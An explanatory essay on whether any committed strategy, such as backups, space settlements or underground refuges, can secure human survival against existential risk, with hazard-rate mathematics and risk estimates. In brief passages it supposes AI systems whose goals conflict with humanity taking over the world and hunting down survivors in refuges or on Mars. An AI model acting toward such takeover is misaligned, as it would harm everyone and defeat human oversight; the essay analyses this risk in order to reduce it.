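# Whether any strategy can reliably secure human survival against existential risk

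## What would it mean for a strategy to secure human survival?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence beyond human control. Many proposals would reduce these risks piecemeal, through measures such as arms treaties or better vaccines. Others would commit humanity for generations to a single course meant to keep it safe, such as settling other planets or placing the whole world under one government. Whether any such course could secure human survival depends a good deal on what "secure" means, since the word can be used for claims of very different strength.

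The idea of human extinction as a natural and final event is much newer than stories about the end of the world. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, point out that the ancient stories were religious and ended with humanity surviving, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through an eternal cycle of rebirth. Scientists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that bones from Siberia and North America had belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Apart from the slow running-down of the universe, they agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone until the second half of the twentieth century. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Most of the faiths and political traditions that people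 might now use to protect humanity developed before anyone recognized this problem.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its first careful definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect, how badly they affect each person, and how probable they are. Some global disasters are "endurable". A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover. An existential disaster is both global and terminal. It either wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduces its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known book on the subject, uses a similar idea, focusing on the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That can happen through extinction,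 a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia that nobody can ever end.

These outcomes need to be distinguished because a strategy may prevent one and cause another. A world government strong enough to stop every war and inspect every laboratory would presumably lower the risk of extinction. But if it turned tyrannical, the same powers would let it put down any revolt, and no foreign state would be left to oppose it. Destroying all advanced technology might likewise prevent engineered plagues but cause a permanent collapse.

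There is also some disagreement about what counts as a loss. Bostrom divided existential disasters into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings), "shrieks" (an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilisation gradually loses whatever made it valuable). Beard and Torres trace this early work to an explicitly transhumanist outlook, which favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. Someone who rejects that outlook could count a crunch as a success if people lived contentedly and indefinitely as they do now. So anyone who claims that a strategy secures "survival" has to specify whether bare survival is enough.

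### Three claims about a committed strategy

A committed strategy is one that people follow for generations, even when there is evidence against it. Such a strategy may be technological, political, ideological or religious. People might build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, and entrust it with protecting humanity. They might set up a permanent world government. A whole civilisation might adopt transhumanism as a creed that no later generation may abandon. A religious community might keep its faith because it believes that obeying divine law will preserve humankind.

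Unlike ordinary policy, some strategies for securing human survival are designed so that later generations cannot revise them. The appeal is understandable, since the threats will outlast any one government and a safeguard offers little protection if the next generation can drop it. But if the strategy is wrong, nobody can correct it. That matters more for existential risks than for most others because, as Bostrom argued, humanity cannot handle them by trial and error. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering many of them, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

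Someone who recommends a committed strategy could be claiming that it guarantees survival, with a probability of exactly one. A weaker claim is that the strategy is reliable, meaning it gives a high probability of survival over a stated period, based on evidence others can examine. They could also be claiming that it is robust, meaning it performs acceptably under many different assumptions about the threats, including unlikely ones.

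A guarantee is the easiest of these to refute, because any probability of failure above zero is enough. Refuting it doesn't show that the strategy is unreliable. Engineers build reliable bridges without being able to guarantee that they will never fail, although the comparison with humanity is limited because engineers have thousands of other bridges to learn from. Reliability also means little without a stated period. A 99% chance of surviving each decade makes catastrophe almost certain over ten thousand years.

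One strategy can also be more reliable while another is more robust. Suppose planners think the next great threat is 95% likely to be a pandemic and 5% likely to be something else. Strategy A gives a 99% chance of surviving a pandemic but only a 10% chance of surviving anything else. Strategy B gives a 90% chance in both cases. If the planners' forecast is right, A gives an overall survival chance of about 94.6%, compared with 90% for B. If the two kinds of threat are in fact equally likely, A's figure falls to 54.5% and B's stays at 90%. A is therefore more reliable for planners who trust their forecast, but B is more robust to errors in it.

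### How risk accumulates

Any claim about survival over long periods rests on two quantities. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in one period, given that humanity has survived up to then. The cumulative risk is the probability that catastrophe happens at some point in a long run of periods. If the hazard rates in successive centuries are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is

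S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ),

and the cumulative risk is 1 − S(n). When the hazard rate stays at the same value h, the product reduces to (1 − h)ⁿ.

At a constant hazard rate of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. At a constant 0.1% per century, the chance is about 99% over ten centuries but falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, over a thousand.

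| Hazard rate per century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries | Survive 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. For humanity to have even a 5% chance of surviving that long again, the risk of extinction would have to stay at about 0.1% per century.

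This arithmetic suits sudden disasters better than slow ones, because a "whimper" has no obvious century in which it happens. It also makes long survival look less likely than it is when a best guess is treated as the known hazard rate. Suppose the rate per century is constant but unknown, with even odds that it is 1 in 30 or 3 in 10. The average is still 1 in 6, but the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 37%, because humanity has a good chance of surviving at the lower rate and almost none at the higher one.

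### Ord's existential security

A successful strategy would have to bring about what Ord calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it is the first of three stages in the plan for humanity that he sets out in *The Precipice*. In the second, which he calls the Long Reflection, humanity would work out what kind of future would be best, and in the third it would achieve that future. *Existential security*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, divides the first stage into "preserving" humanity's potential by dealing with the most pressing risks and "protecting" it by virtually eliminating later ones. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that humanity was still mainly responding to urgent risks, and that building norms, treaties and institutions to keep risk low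 would take decades.

Ord wants humanity to secure its safety first and choose its ultimate aims afterwards, at leisure. People who adopt an ideology or religion as a committed strategy typically reverse this order. They fix their aims at the start and expect safety to follow from keeping to them.

It is also easy to confuse different claims about survival when discussing existential security. The EA Forum entry defines existential security as a stable state of negligible risk, which would make survival reliable, but then describes the task as "making eventual failure impossible", which would guarantee it. Ord thinks zero risk is impossible to reach and that trying to reach it might do harm. Because even a small constant risk adds up, he wants the risk per century to keep falling. But "low" risk has no agreed number, so two people could share the aim, set thresholds that differ by a factor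 of a hundred, and disagree about whether a given strategy had met it.

### How high is the risk now?

The most quoted estimate of total existential risk comes from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The largest part was AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing, at 1 in 10. He put pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. These figures are his considered judgements, and he warned readers not to take them as precise or completely objective, since they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes that warning and adds that people may anchor on the figures too strongly.

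In a 2024 talk, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new numbers. He had rounded most of his original estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much. In his view, climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range of scenarios and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was close to expiring. He saw large changes affecting the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear overall direction.

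Ord notes that estimates of climate risk fell partly because people cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and partly because scientists learned that the most extreme warming had always been less likely than they thought. Only the first reason shows that people's actions reduced the risk, so a falling estimate is weak evidence that a strategy is working.

In 2020 he called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative in the book. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) he said it was certainly less speculative now, and that AI posed the most risk of any source at the moment. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, with wide uncertainty on both sides. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to. If AI makes up most of the total risk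 and arrives roughly when he expects, the danger is concentrated in a few decades, which is a reason not to read 1 in 6 as a rate that will repeat every century. Some researchers go further and expect risk to drop to a very low level once humanity is through the present period.

Survey estimates of existential risk vary widely. The largest forecasting tournament on the subject ran from June to October 2022 and included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading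 others, but few changed their minds.

The forecasters' record does not show whom to believe about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers had since become known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But people's accuracy on these short-range questions did not correlate with their estimates of long-run risk. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked, at least among laypeople. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages.

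The newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. If AI advances rapidly up to 2030, the median expert expects a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe. If AI progress is slow, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is put at 2%.

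None of these surveys directly updates Ord's number. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so a 6% or 1% chance of extinction is compatible with a higher total risk. Humanity might well recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of its people, so a 15% chance of such a disaster doesn't support a 1 in 6 chance of a permanent one. The disagreement still greatly affects how much a strategy could achieve. If the hazard rate is 1 in 6 per century, permanently halving it raises the chance of surviving ten centuries from 16% to 42%. If the rate is 1%, the same halving raises that chance from 90% to 95%.

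## Can any strategy guarantee survival for ever?

No strategy can guarantee survival for ever if even one century carries some risk. Humanity would have to survive every century, so its chance of lasting for ever can't be higher than its chance of surviving the most dangerous one. If Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk over the next hundred years is right, that chance is at most 5 in 6, however safe people become afterwards. Physics also seems to rule out reducing the risk to exactly zero in every century. Sandberg and Armstrong argue in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012) that a finite object can always meet a random quantum fluctuation that none of its safeguards can withstand.

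Whether humanity could have any chance of lasting for ever, and whether that chance could be a good one, depends on how the hazard rate changes over time.

### Why a constant risk is fatal

If the hazard rate is constant and above zero, each century multiplies the chance of survival by the same number below one, so the chance eventually falls below any positive level. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, it falls below one in a million after 76 centuries. At a risk of 0.1% that takes about 13,800 centuries, and at a risk of one in a million it takes nearly 14 million. The chance of surviving for ever is therefore exactly zero.

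In *Nuclear War*, an essay written during the Cold War, the electrical engineer Hellman compared nuclear deterrence to repeated games of Russian roulette. Someone who plays with one bullet in a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone with a six-chambered one, but will still eventually die from playing. Similarly, Hellman thought that cutting the world's arsenals from 50,000 weapons to 25,000 would delay a nuclear war but not prevent it, because every crisis and false alarm would still carry some risk of war. The argument is sound if the yearly chance of war settles at some level above zero, but it fails if people keep reducing that chance.

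Peace would not be enough either. Ord put the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). If a world government ended war and laboratory accidents but did nothing about natural hazards, and that risk stayed constant, humanity would last a million years on average, but its chance of lasting for ever would still be zero. The risk would not stay constant if people learned to deflect asteroids, which they could.

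The risk doesn't even have to recur every century. Steel (2014), in *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, proves that extinction is certain as long as, at every point in the future, the survivors still face at least some fixed chance ε of dying out eventually. Let P be the chance that extinction ever happens and pₙ the chance that it has happened by century n. Then

P ≥ pₙ + ε(1 − pₙ),

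because those who are still alive at century n face a further risk of at least ε. As n grows, pₙ approaches P, so P ≥ P + ε(1 − P). That can only be true if P is one. A political order might therefore keep the peace for ten thousand years at a stretch and still be doomed, if there were always at least a 1% chance that it would one day end in extinction.

"Certain" here means having a probability of one, which is slightly weaker than logical necessity. A fair coin could land heads for ever, although the probability of that is zero in the standard theory. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) instead gives such a run an infinitesimal probability, using hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than every positive fraction. The distinction matters in some philosophical problems about infinity, but for anyone choosing a strategy, an infinitesimal chance of success is about as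 useful as none.

### How fast the hazard rate has to fall

Humanity has some chance of surviving for ever if and only if no hazard rate equals one and the hazard rates add up to a finite number.

To see why an infinite sum is fatal, note that 1 − h, the chance of surviving one century, is never larger than e⁻ʰ, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying these terms together gives

S(n) ≤ e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

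If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and takes the chance of survival with it.

Now suppose the hazard rates for all future centuries add up to a finite number. Then from some century onwards, the remaining rates add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so if humanity reaches that century, it has a better than even chance of never meeting a catastrophe. Humanity also has some chance of reaching that century, because none of the earlier hazard rates equals one. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

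Statisticians and economists use the same condition. Statisticians who study survival times call the share of cases in which the event never happens the "cure fraction", and *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that this share is positive when the cumulative hazard stays finite. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their economic model of catastrophe on this finite-hazard condition.

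Take a risk of 1 in 6 that stays the same every century. The sum 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 + … is infinite, so extinction is certain. If the risk halves every century, the sum is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + … = 1/3, and the chance of surviving for ever is

5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 × 47/48 × … ≈ 70%.

Nearly all the danger then comes in the first ten centuries. The chance of surviving them is just over 70%, and the chance of surviving for ever is only a small fraction of a percentage point lower.

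A falling hazard rate does not always leave a chance of surviving for ever. If the risk of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of survival is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, in which each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This chance is 1 in 100 after 99 centuries and approaches zero over time. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is exactly one half. *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) derives this result for a number whose random digits may stop at any step.

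| Hazard rates in successive centuries | Sum of all the rates | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, constant | infinite | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | infinite | 0 |
| 1 in 6, falling by 1% each century | 16.7 | about 1 in 37 million |
| 1 in 6, falling by a tenth each century | 1.67 | 17% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.64 | 50% |
| 1 in 6, halving each century | 0.33 | 70% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 0.1 | 90% |

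The last row is Ord's own example from *The Precipice*. The same steady improvement gives a 90% chance of survival if the risk starts at 1%, but only 17% if it starts at 1 in 6.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) examines what it would take for anything from computer data to a civilisation to last for ever, and offers a good way to compare sequences of yearly survival chances. Eubanks calls a sequence "survivable" if multiplying all its chances together gives a number above zero. A survivable sequence's "years at risk" is the number of years at the first year's level of danger that would be as deadly as the entire future. In the simplest family, the chance of surviving year t is p raised to the power bᵗ⁻¹, where p is the chance of surviving the first year and b is at least 0 and less than 1. The exponents 1, b, b² and so on add up to 1/(1 − b), so the chance of surviving for ever is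 p^(1/(1 − b)). If b is 0.6, the whole future is as dangerous as two and a half years like the first.

The same formula works for centuries. If p is 5/6 and b is one half, all of future time is as dangerous as two centuries with a 1 in 6 risk each, so the chance of surviving it is (5/6)², or about 69%.

Eubanks also describes sequences that improve much more slowly, in which the yearly survival chance is exp(−c/n^(1+ε)) for some positive constants c and ε. These are survivable however small ε is, but they contain at least 1/ε years at risk. If ε is 0.01 and the first year carries a risk of 1 in 6, the chance of lasting for ever is no better than about 1 in 80 million. So saying that a strategy gives "some chance" of unlimited survival means little without saying how large that chance is.

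If the hazard rate halved every century from 1 in 6, the risk from all sources combined would be about 1 in 6,000 in the eleventh century and 1 in 6 billion in the thirty-first. Ord argues, in a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, an EA Forum post, that the risk could keep falling even with constant effort, because some work done now, such as building institutions to manage existential risk, would also protect many later centuries. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent. Both points are plausible, but they are much better evidence that the risk would fall than that it would fall at any particular rate. If the decline levelled off at one in a billion per century, the chance of surviving for ever would be zero.

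### Backup copies

One way to lower the hazard rate is to make every settlement or archive steadily safer. Sandberg and Armstrong looked at another, keeping several copies of whatever is meant to survive. For data, a copy is another disk, and for humanity it might be another self-sufficient settlement that could repopulate the rest. The method only works if the survival of any one copy counts as success.

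In this model, each copy has the same probability µ of failing in each period, independently of the others. The survivors replace failed copies before the next period begins. Everything ends only if all N copies fail in the same period, which has probability µᴺ. If µ is one half and there are ten copies, this happens in 1 period out of 1,024 on average.

A fixed number of copies is still fatal in the long run, because µᴺ is then a constant hazard rate. The number has to grow with time. Eubanks studied the case in which people start with one copy and add one more in every period. If each copy fails half the time, the chance of surviving for ever is

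1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

Most of the risk here comes from starting with a single copy, which has a 50% chance of being lost in the first period. Starting with five copies and adding one per period would give about a 94% chance of surviving for ever, and starting with ten would raise it to 99.8%. Starting with still more copies can bring the chance arbitrarily close to 100% without ever reaching it.

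Sandberg and Armstrong showed that the number of copies can grow far more slowly than this. Let the number at time t be the logarithm of t to some base a, written logₐ t. The hazard rate is then

µ^(logₐ t) = t⁻ˢ, where s = ln(1/µ) / ln a.

A sum of the form 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … is finite only when s is greater than one. That happens when ln a is smaller than ln(1/µ), so the base has to satisfy

1 < a < 1/µ.

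The lower limit ensures that the logarithm increases with time. Because the logarithm of one is zero, the formula gives no copies at t = 1, and extinction would be immediate. Using 1 + logₐ t copies solves this by starting with one copy. It also multiplies every hazard rate by µ, so their sum stays finite. Rounding up to whole copies can only reduce the risk.

Logarithmic growth in the number of copies can give a chance of surviving for ever, but only if it is fast enough. If each copy again fails half the time, the base must be below 2. With the square root of 2 as the base, the number of copies is 1 + 2 log₂ t, which is 21 after about a thousand periods, 41 after a million and 61 after a billion. The hazard rate in period t is then at most 1/(2t²), and the chance of surviving for ever is at least 35%. With a base of exactly 2, there would be only 11 copies after a thousand periods and 21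 after a million. Extinction would then be certain, because the hazard rates would fall too slowly for their sum to be finite.

The better each copy is protected, the fewer copies are needed. If the risk to a single copy falls in proportion to 1/t, that copy is certain to be lost eventually, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that one more copy is enough to remove that certainty. The probability that both fail together is proportional to 1/t², and those probabilities have a finite sum.

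A theorem by the mathematician Peter Jagers, which Steel discusses, explains why growth is so important when each copy's risk stays the same. Suppose that a population of any given size always has at least some minimum chance of eventually dying out, whatever its history, though this minimum may be smaller for larger populations. Then, with probability one, the population will either die out or grow without limit. A civilisation that caps its size can avoid certain extinction only by becoming safer and safer at the same size, which would break the theorem's assumption. Eubanks draws a similar contrast between surviving by being many and surviving by being smart.

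### Risks that all copies share

All these results assume that the copies fail independently. But a single cause could destroy them all, which is called a common-mode failure. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet hitting the planet where all the copies are stored.

Even a small constant risk shared by all copies reduces the chance of surviving for ever to zero. Suppose the strategy that starts with ten copies and adds one per period also faces a 0.1% chance in each period of an event that destroys every copy. The chance of surviving n periods then can't exceed 0.999ⁿ. After ten thousand periods it is at most about 1 in 22,000, compared with 99.8% without the shared risk. Adding copies faster doesn't change this. With ten copies, the chance that all of them fail separately in the same period is about 0.1%, the same as the shared risk. With twenty it is about one in a million, so further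 copies reduce only a risk that is already negligible.

The result is less bleak if the copies' fates are only partly linked. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which a fraction of the copies always survive or perish together, while the rest are independent. The linked copies count as one. If nine-tenths of them are linked, it takes 400 copies to provide the protection of 41 independent ones. That is about ten times as many, but the number still only has to grow logarithmically.

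They also allow for stronger links, as long as the risk to the whole population keeps falling towards zero as the number of copies increases. If it takes N² partly linked copies to match N independent ones, the required number grows over time as the square of a logarithm, which is still very slow. If the number needed to match N independent copies rises exponentially with N, the number of copies has to grow appreciably, at a roughly linear rate. If it rises as the exponential of an exponential, the number of copies has to grow exponentially with time.

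The condition that more copies bring less risk is easy to violate. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection of backups could become a tempting target for terrorists, so adding to it might even increase the danger. The system that maintains the copies can also fail, either by not noticing that a copy is gone or by replacing a good copy with a faulty one. They suggest keeping several independent maintenance systems, with another system above them to replace any that break, in an arrangement that slowly grows like a tree. This would reduce failures that begin inside the scheme, but a mistake in its basic design could still affect every branch, and outside events could still reach all the copies. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common-mode risks to dominate in practice.

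### Physical limits

The number of copies can also grow no faster than the cube of time, because each copy needs some matter and energy and nothing can spread faster than light. This is far more than enough for logarithmic growth, but too slow for the exponential growth that the most strongly linked copies would need.

The accelerating expansion of space sets a firmer limit. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord calculates that humanity could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies, even if it set out now at the speed of light. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach. Any strategy that depends on growing without limit would therefore run out of material. This would take an extraordinarily long time if the number of copies grew only logarithmically. If each copy had a 50% chance of failing in each period, fewer than 700 copies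 would be needed even after 10¹⁰⁰ periods. But once the number of copies stopped growing, the hazard rate would become constant, and the chance of surviving for ever would fall to zero.

Ord's calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which cosmologists have recently begun to debate. Lea reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) that the expansion is still speeding up. But results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, suggest that the acceleration is weakening. Schilling reports in *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) that the survey team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong.

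If the acceleration stopped for good, the limits Ord describes might no longer apply, and there might be room for more copies. If the expansion went into reverse, the universe would eventually collapse and destroy every copy at once. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one simple model of weakening dark energy to the observations and found a 93.8% probability of eventual collapse. That figure assumes the model is right and depends on the datasets and starting assumptions, so it isn't the overall probability that the universe will collapse.

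Sandberg and Armstrong consider the instability of matter more serious than the limit on numbers. Eventually there may be no matter left that can store information or support life. They call this the ultimate common-mode risk. In the survival formula, this would be a period with a hazard rate of one, after which earlier precautions would no longer matter.

Surviving for ever may therefore be physically impossible, whatever the strategy. Surviving until the universe makes life impossible is a more sensible aim, and it doesn't require the hazard rate to fall for ever. *What is existential security* gives the example of a limit a trillion years away. If humanity reduced its total risk to 1 in 100 trillion per year and kept it there, its chance of catastrophe before the limit would be about 1%. Sandberg and Armstrong are similarly hopeful that a sensible backup policy could give a good chance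 of survival for the foreseeable future. On these assumptions, humanity could have a good chance of survival but no guarantee. Copies can provide that chance only if people also reduce the risks common to all of them to a very low level.

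## Would settlements in space or refuges on Earth secure survival?

The best-known plan for backing up humanity is to settle another planet. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, wants to make life multiplanetary "to safeguard the existence of humanity" in case of a catastrophe. The physicist Stephen Hawking thought humanity might go extinct if it failed to colonise space within a hundred years. Torres reports both views in a 2018 essay in Nautilus, but argues that spreading into space could make extinction more likely. Other writers propose a refuge on Earth, where a small group would always live sealed off from the outside, ready to rebuild if everyone else died.

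A second population prevents extinction only if the disaster that kills everyone else fails to reach it, and only if it can then live on alone. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a century of a disaster that kills everyone else. If a settlement has an even chance of escaping that disaster, and then a 20% chance of surviving without Earth, it saves humanity in one such disaster out of ten. The risk of extinction falls from 5% to 4.5%. In general, if q is the chance of the disaster, a the chance of escaping it and b the chance of surviving alone afterwards, the risk of extinction is

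q × (1 − ab).

If either a or b is zero, the settlement adds no protection. A Mars base that needs spare parts from Earth would survive a catastrophe there only until an essential part broke.

Whether a threat can reach a second population depends on how it spreads. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe several ways a disaster could kill the last survivors. It could affect every place people might live, as a poison spread through the atmosphere would. People could carry it with them, as they would a virus. Someone could hunt the survivors down. Or the environment could become so hostile that the survivors slowly died out. They suggest shelters against diseases and ruined environments, and settlements on other planets against disasters that cover the whole Earth.

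### From asteroids to hostile AI

A Mars settlement would protect against a large asteroid better than against any other threat, since the same asteroid can't hit both planets. An underground refuge would survive too unless it was close to the impact, and its residents could grow food under artificial light while dust blocked the sun. But the risk is very small. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who strongly favours settlement, cites a traditional estimate of about 1 in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century, for an impact that kills everyone. People can also track asteroids and learn to deflect them. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* quotes Ord's judgement that "no other existential risk is as well-handled".

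After a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. A self-sufficient Mars settlement would escape this nuclear winter if the war stayed on Earth, and a refuge with its own food supply could wait it out. But some people outside would probably also survive. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) points to the grain stores, livestock and fisheries that would remain, and to the people who lived through the huge Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago. He thinks a refuge would be decisive only in rather special circumstances, such as if the survivors outside fought over the food or shared it so evenly that nobody had enough to last.

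Isolation should help most against an engineered pandemic. The voyage to Mars takes eight or nine months, so infected passengers would probably fall ill on the way. A refuge on Earth has no such natural quarantine, and people who fled to it after an outbreak began might bring the disease with them, so people would need to be living there already.

Whole territories can serve as pandemic refuges for a while. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* draws lessons from places highly motivated to keep COVID-19 out, such as China and Western Australia. While the underlying paper was under review, China struggled to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to open its borders. A refuge meant to outlast a worse disease would have to stay closed even when its residents badly wanted to leave.

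Neither settlements nor refuges would help much against a hostile AI powerful enough to defeat everyone else. Beckstead assumes it could easily destroy any survivors. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a defence of settlement, suggests that even an advanced superintelligence might struggle to cross the vacuum between worlds. This seems optimistic to me for Mars, where people would depend on computers for air and power and would presumably stay in radio contact with Earth.

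By Ord's estimates, a settlement that removed every other risk but did nothing about AI would still leave an existential risk of about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years.

In a war between Earth and Mars, a Mars settlement meant as a backup for humanity would become a target. The Space Review argues that settlements in space are so fragile that settlers would avoid pointless provocations, but the same fragility would make the settlements easy to destroy. A refuge on Earth would not create a new rival power, and it might survive such a war if its location stayed secret.

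### Living without Earth

Nobody knows how few people could keep the species going. Karim Jebari, a philosopher who supports refuges, puts the minimum at about 80 in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2015), because a genetic study suggests that roughly that many people founded the population of the Americas. The researcher Jason Matheny, whom Beckstead quotes, says that fewer than 100 founders settled the Americas and Polynesia, and that 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth. These cases show that a very small group can succeed, but not how often such groups fail, because the ones that died out left no descendants to study.

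Keeping machines running may take far more people than avoiding inbreeding does. In another passage Beckstead quotes, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a hundred people can't support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He expects survivors on Earth to start again as hunter-gatherers, and would populate a refuge with people who already live that way. Settlers on Mars couldn't live as hunter-gatherers, because even breathing would depend on equipment that somebody has to repair and eventually replace. Musk has suggested that a self-sustaining Martian city would need about a million people.

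It is also uncertain whether people could have healthy children in a space settlement. If they couldn't, the settlement would always need newcomers from Earth. Weightless astronauts lose bone and muscle, and their immune systems weaken. Gravity on Mars is about a third of Earth's, and on the Moon about a sixth, which may or may not be enough to prevent these problems. Jebari noted that nobody had studied human infants growing up in such conditions. The longest anyone has lived in lunar gravity is about three days, on Apollo 17 in 1972, and nobody has lived in Martian gravity. Rotating space stations might avoid the problem, since their spin imitates gravity, but nobody has built one large enough to live in.

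A settlement or sealed refuge also has to recycle its air and water and produce its own food. Eight people tried this for two years from 1991 in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona. They went hungry, suffered from depression and split into factions. The oxygen level fell substantially, and the managers eventually pumped in more from outside, which nobody could do for a Martian city after Earth's destruction. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes that refuges make food by chemical synthesis and be built near running groundwater or in ice, with pipes to carry away waste heat.

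### Jebari's underground refuge

Jebari borrows the idea of safety barriers from engineering and proposes underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and continuously inhabited. Each would house about 150 people, roughly the number with whom one person can maintain stable relationships. Most residents would be between 18 and 40. The state would choose them by lot, as for jury service, and replace them about once a year. A small permanent staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners would run the refuge. A small nuclear reactor would power lamps for indoor crops, and fish tanks would add variety to the diet, so the refuge could stay closed for decades. It would also hold frozen embryos to increase genetic diversity, along with tools and manuals for rebuilding industry.

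Changing the residents every year avoids the need to find people willing to spend their lives underground, but it weakens the isolation. Jebari asks for a quarantine of at least a few weeks, which might miss a disease with a longer incubation period. He also wants the location to be a state secret, but after twenty years about 3,000 former residents would know something about it.

Jebari's main argument for building on Earth is cost. In 2009, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that a lunar base with a crew of four would cost 35 billion dollars, plus 7.35 billion a year to run, excluding the cost of developing a rocket that could land there. Jebari's colony needs 80 people, so he multiplies both figures by twenty, which gives about 700 billion dollars, plus 150 billion a year. He thinks the true figure could easily be two or three times higher,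 and an industry that could make the colony self-sufficient would cost extra.

He compares the refuge to an Ohio-class submarine, which has a nuclear reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about 2 billion dollars. Even at ten times that cost, a refuge would come to 20 billion dollars, or about 3% of the cost of the lunar colony.

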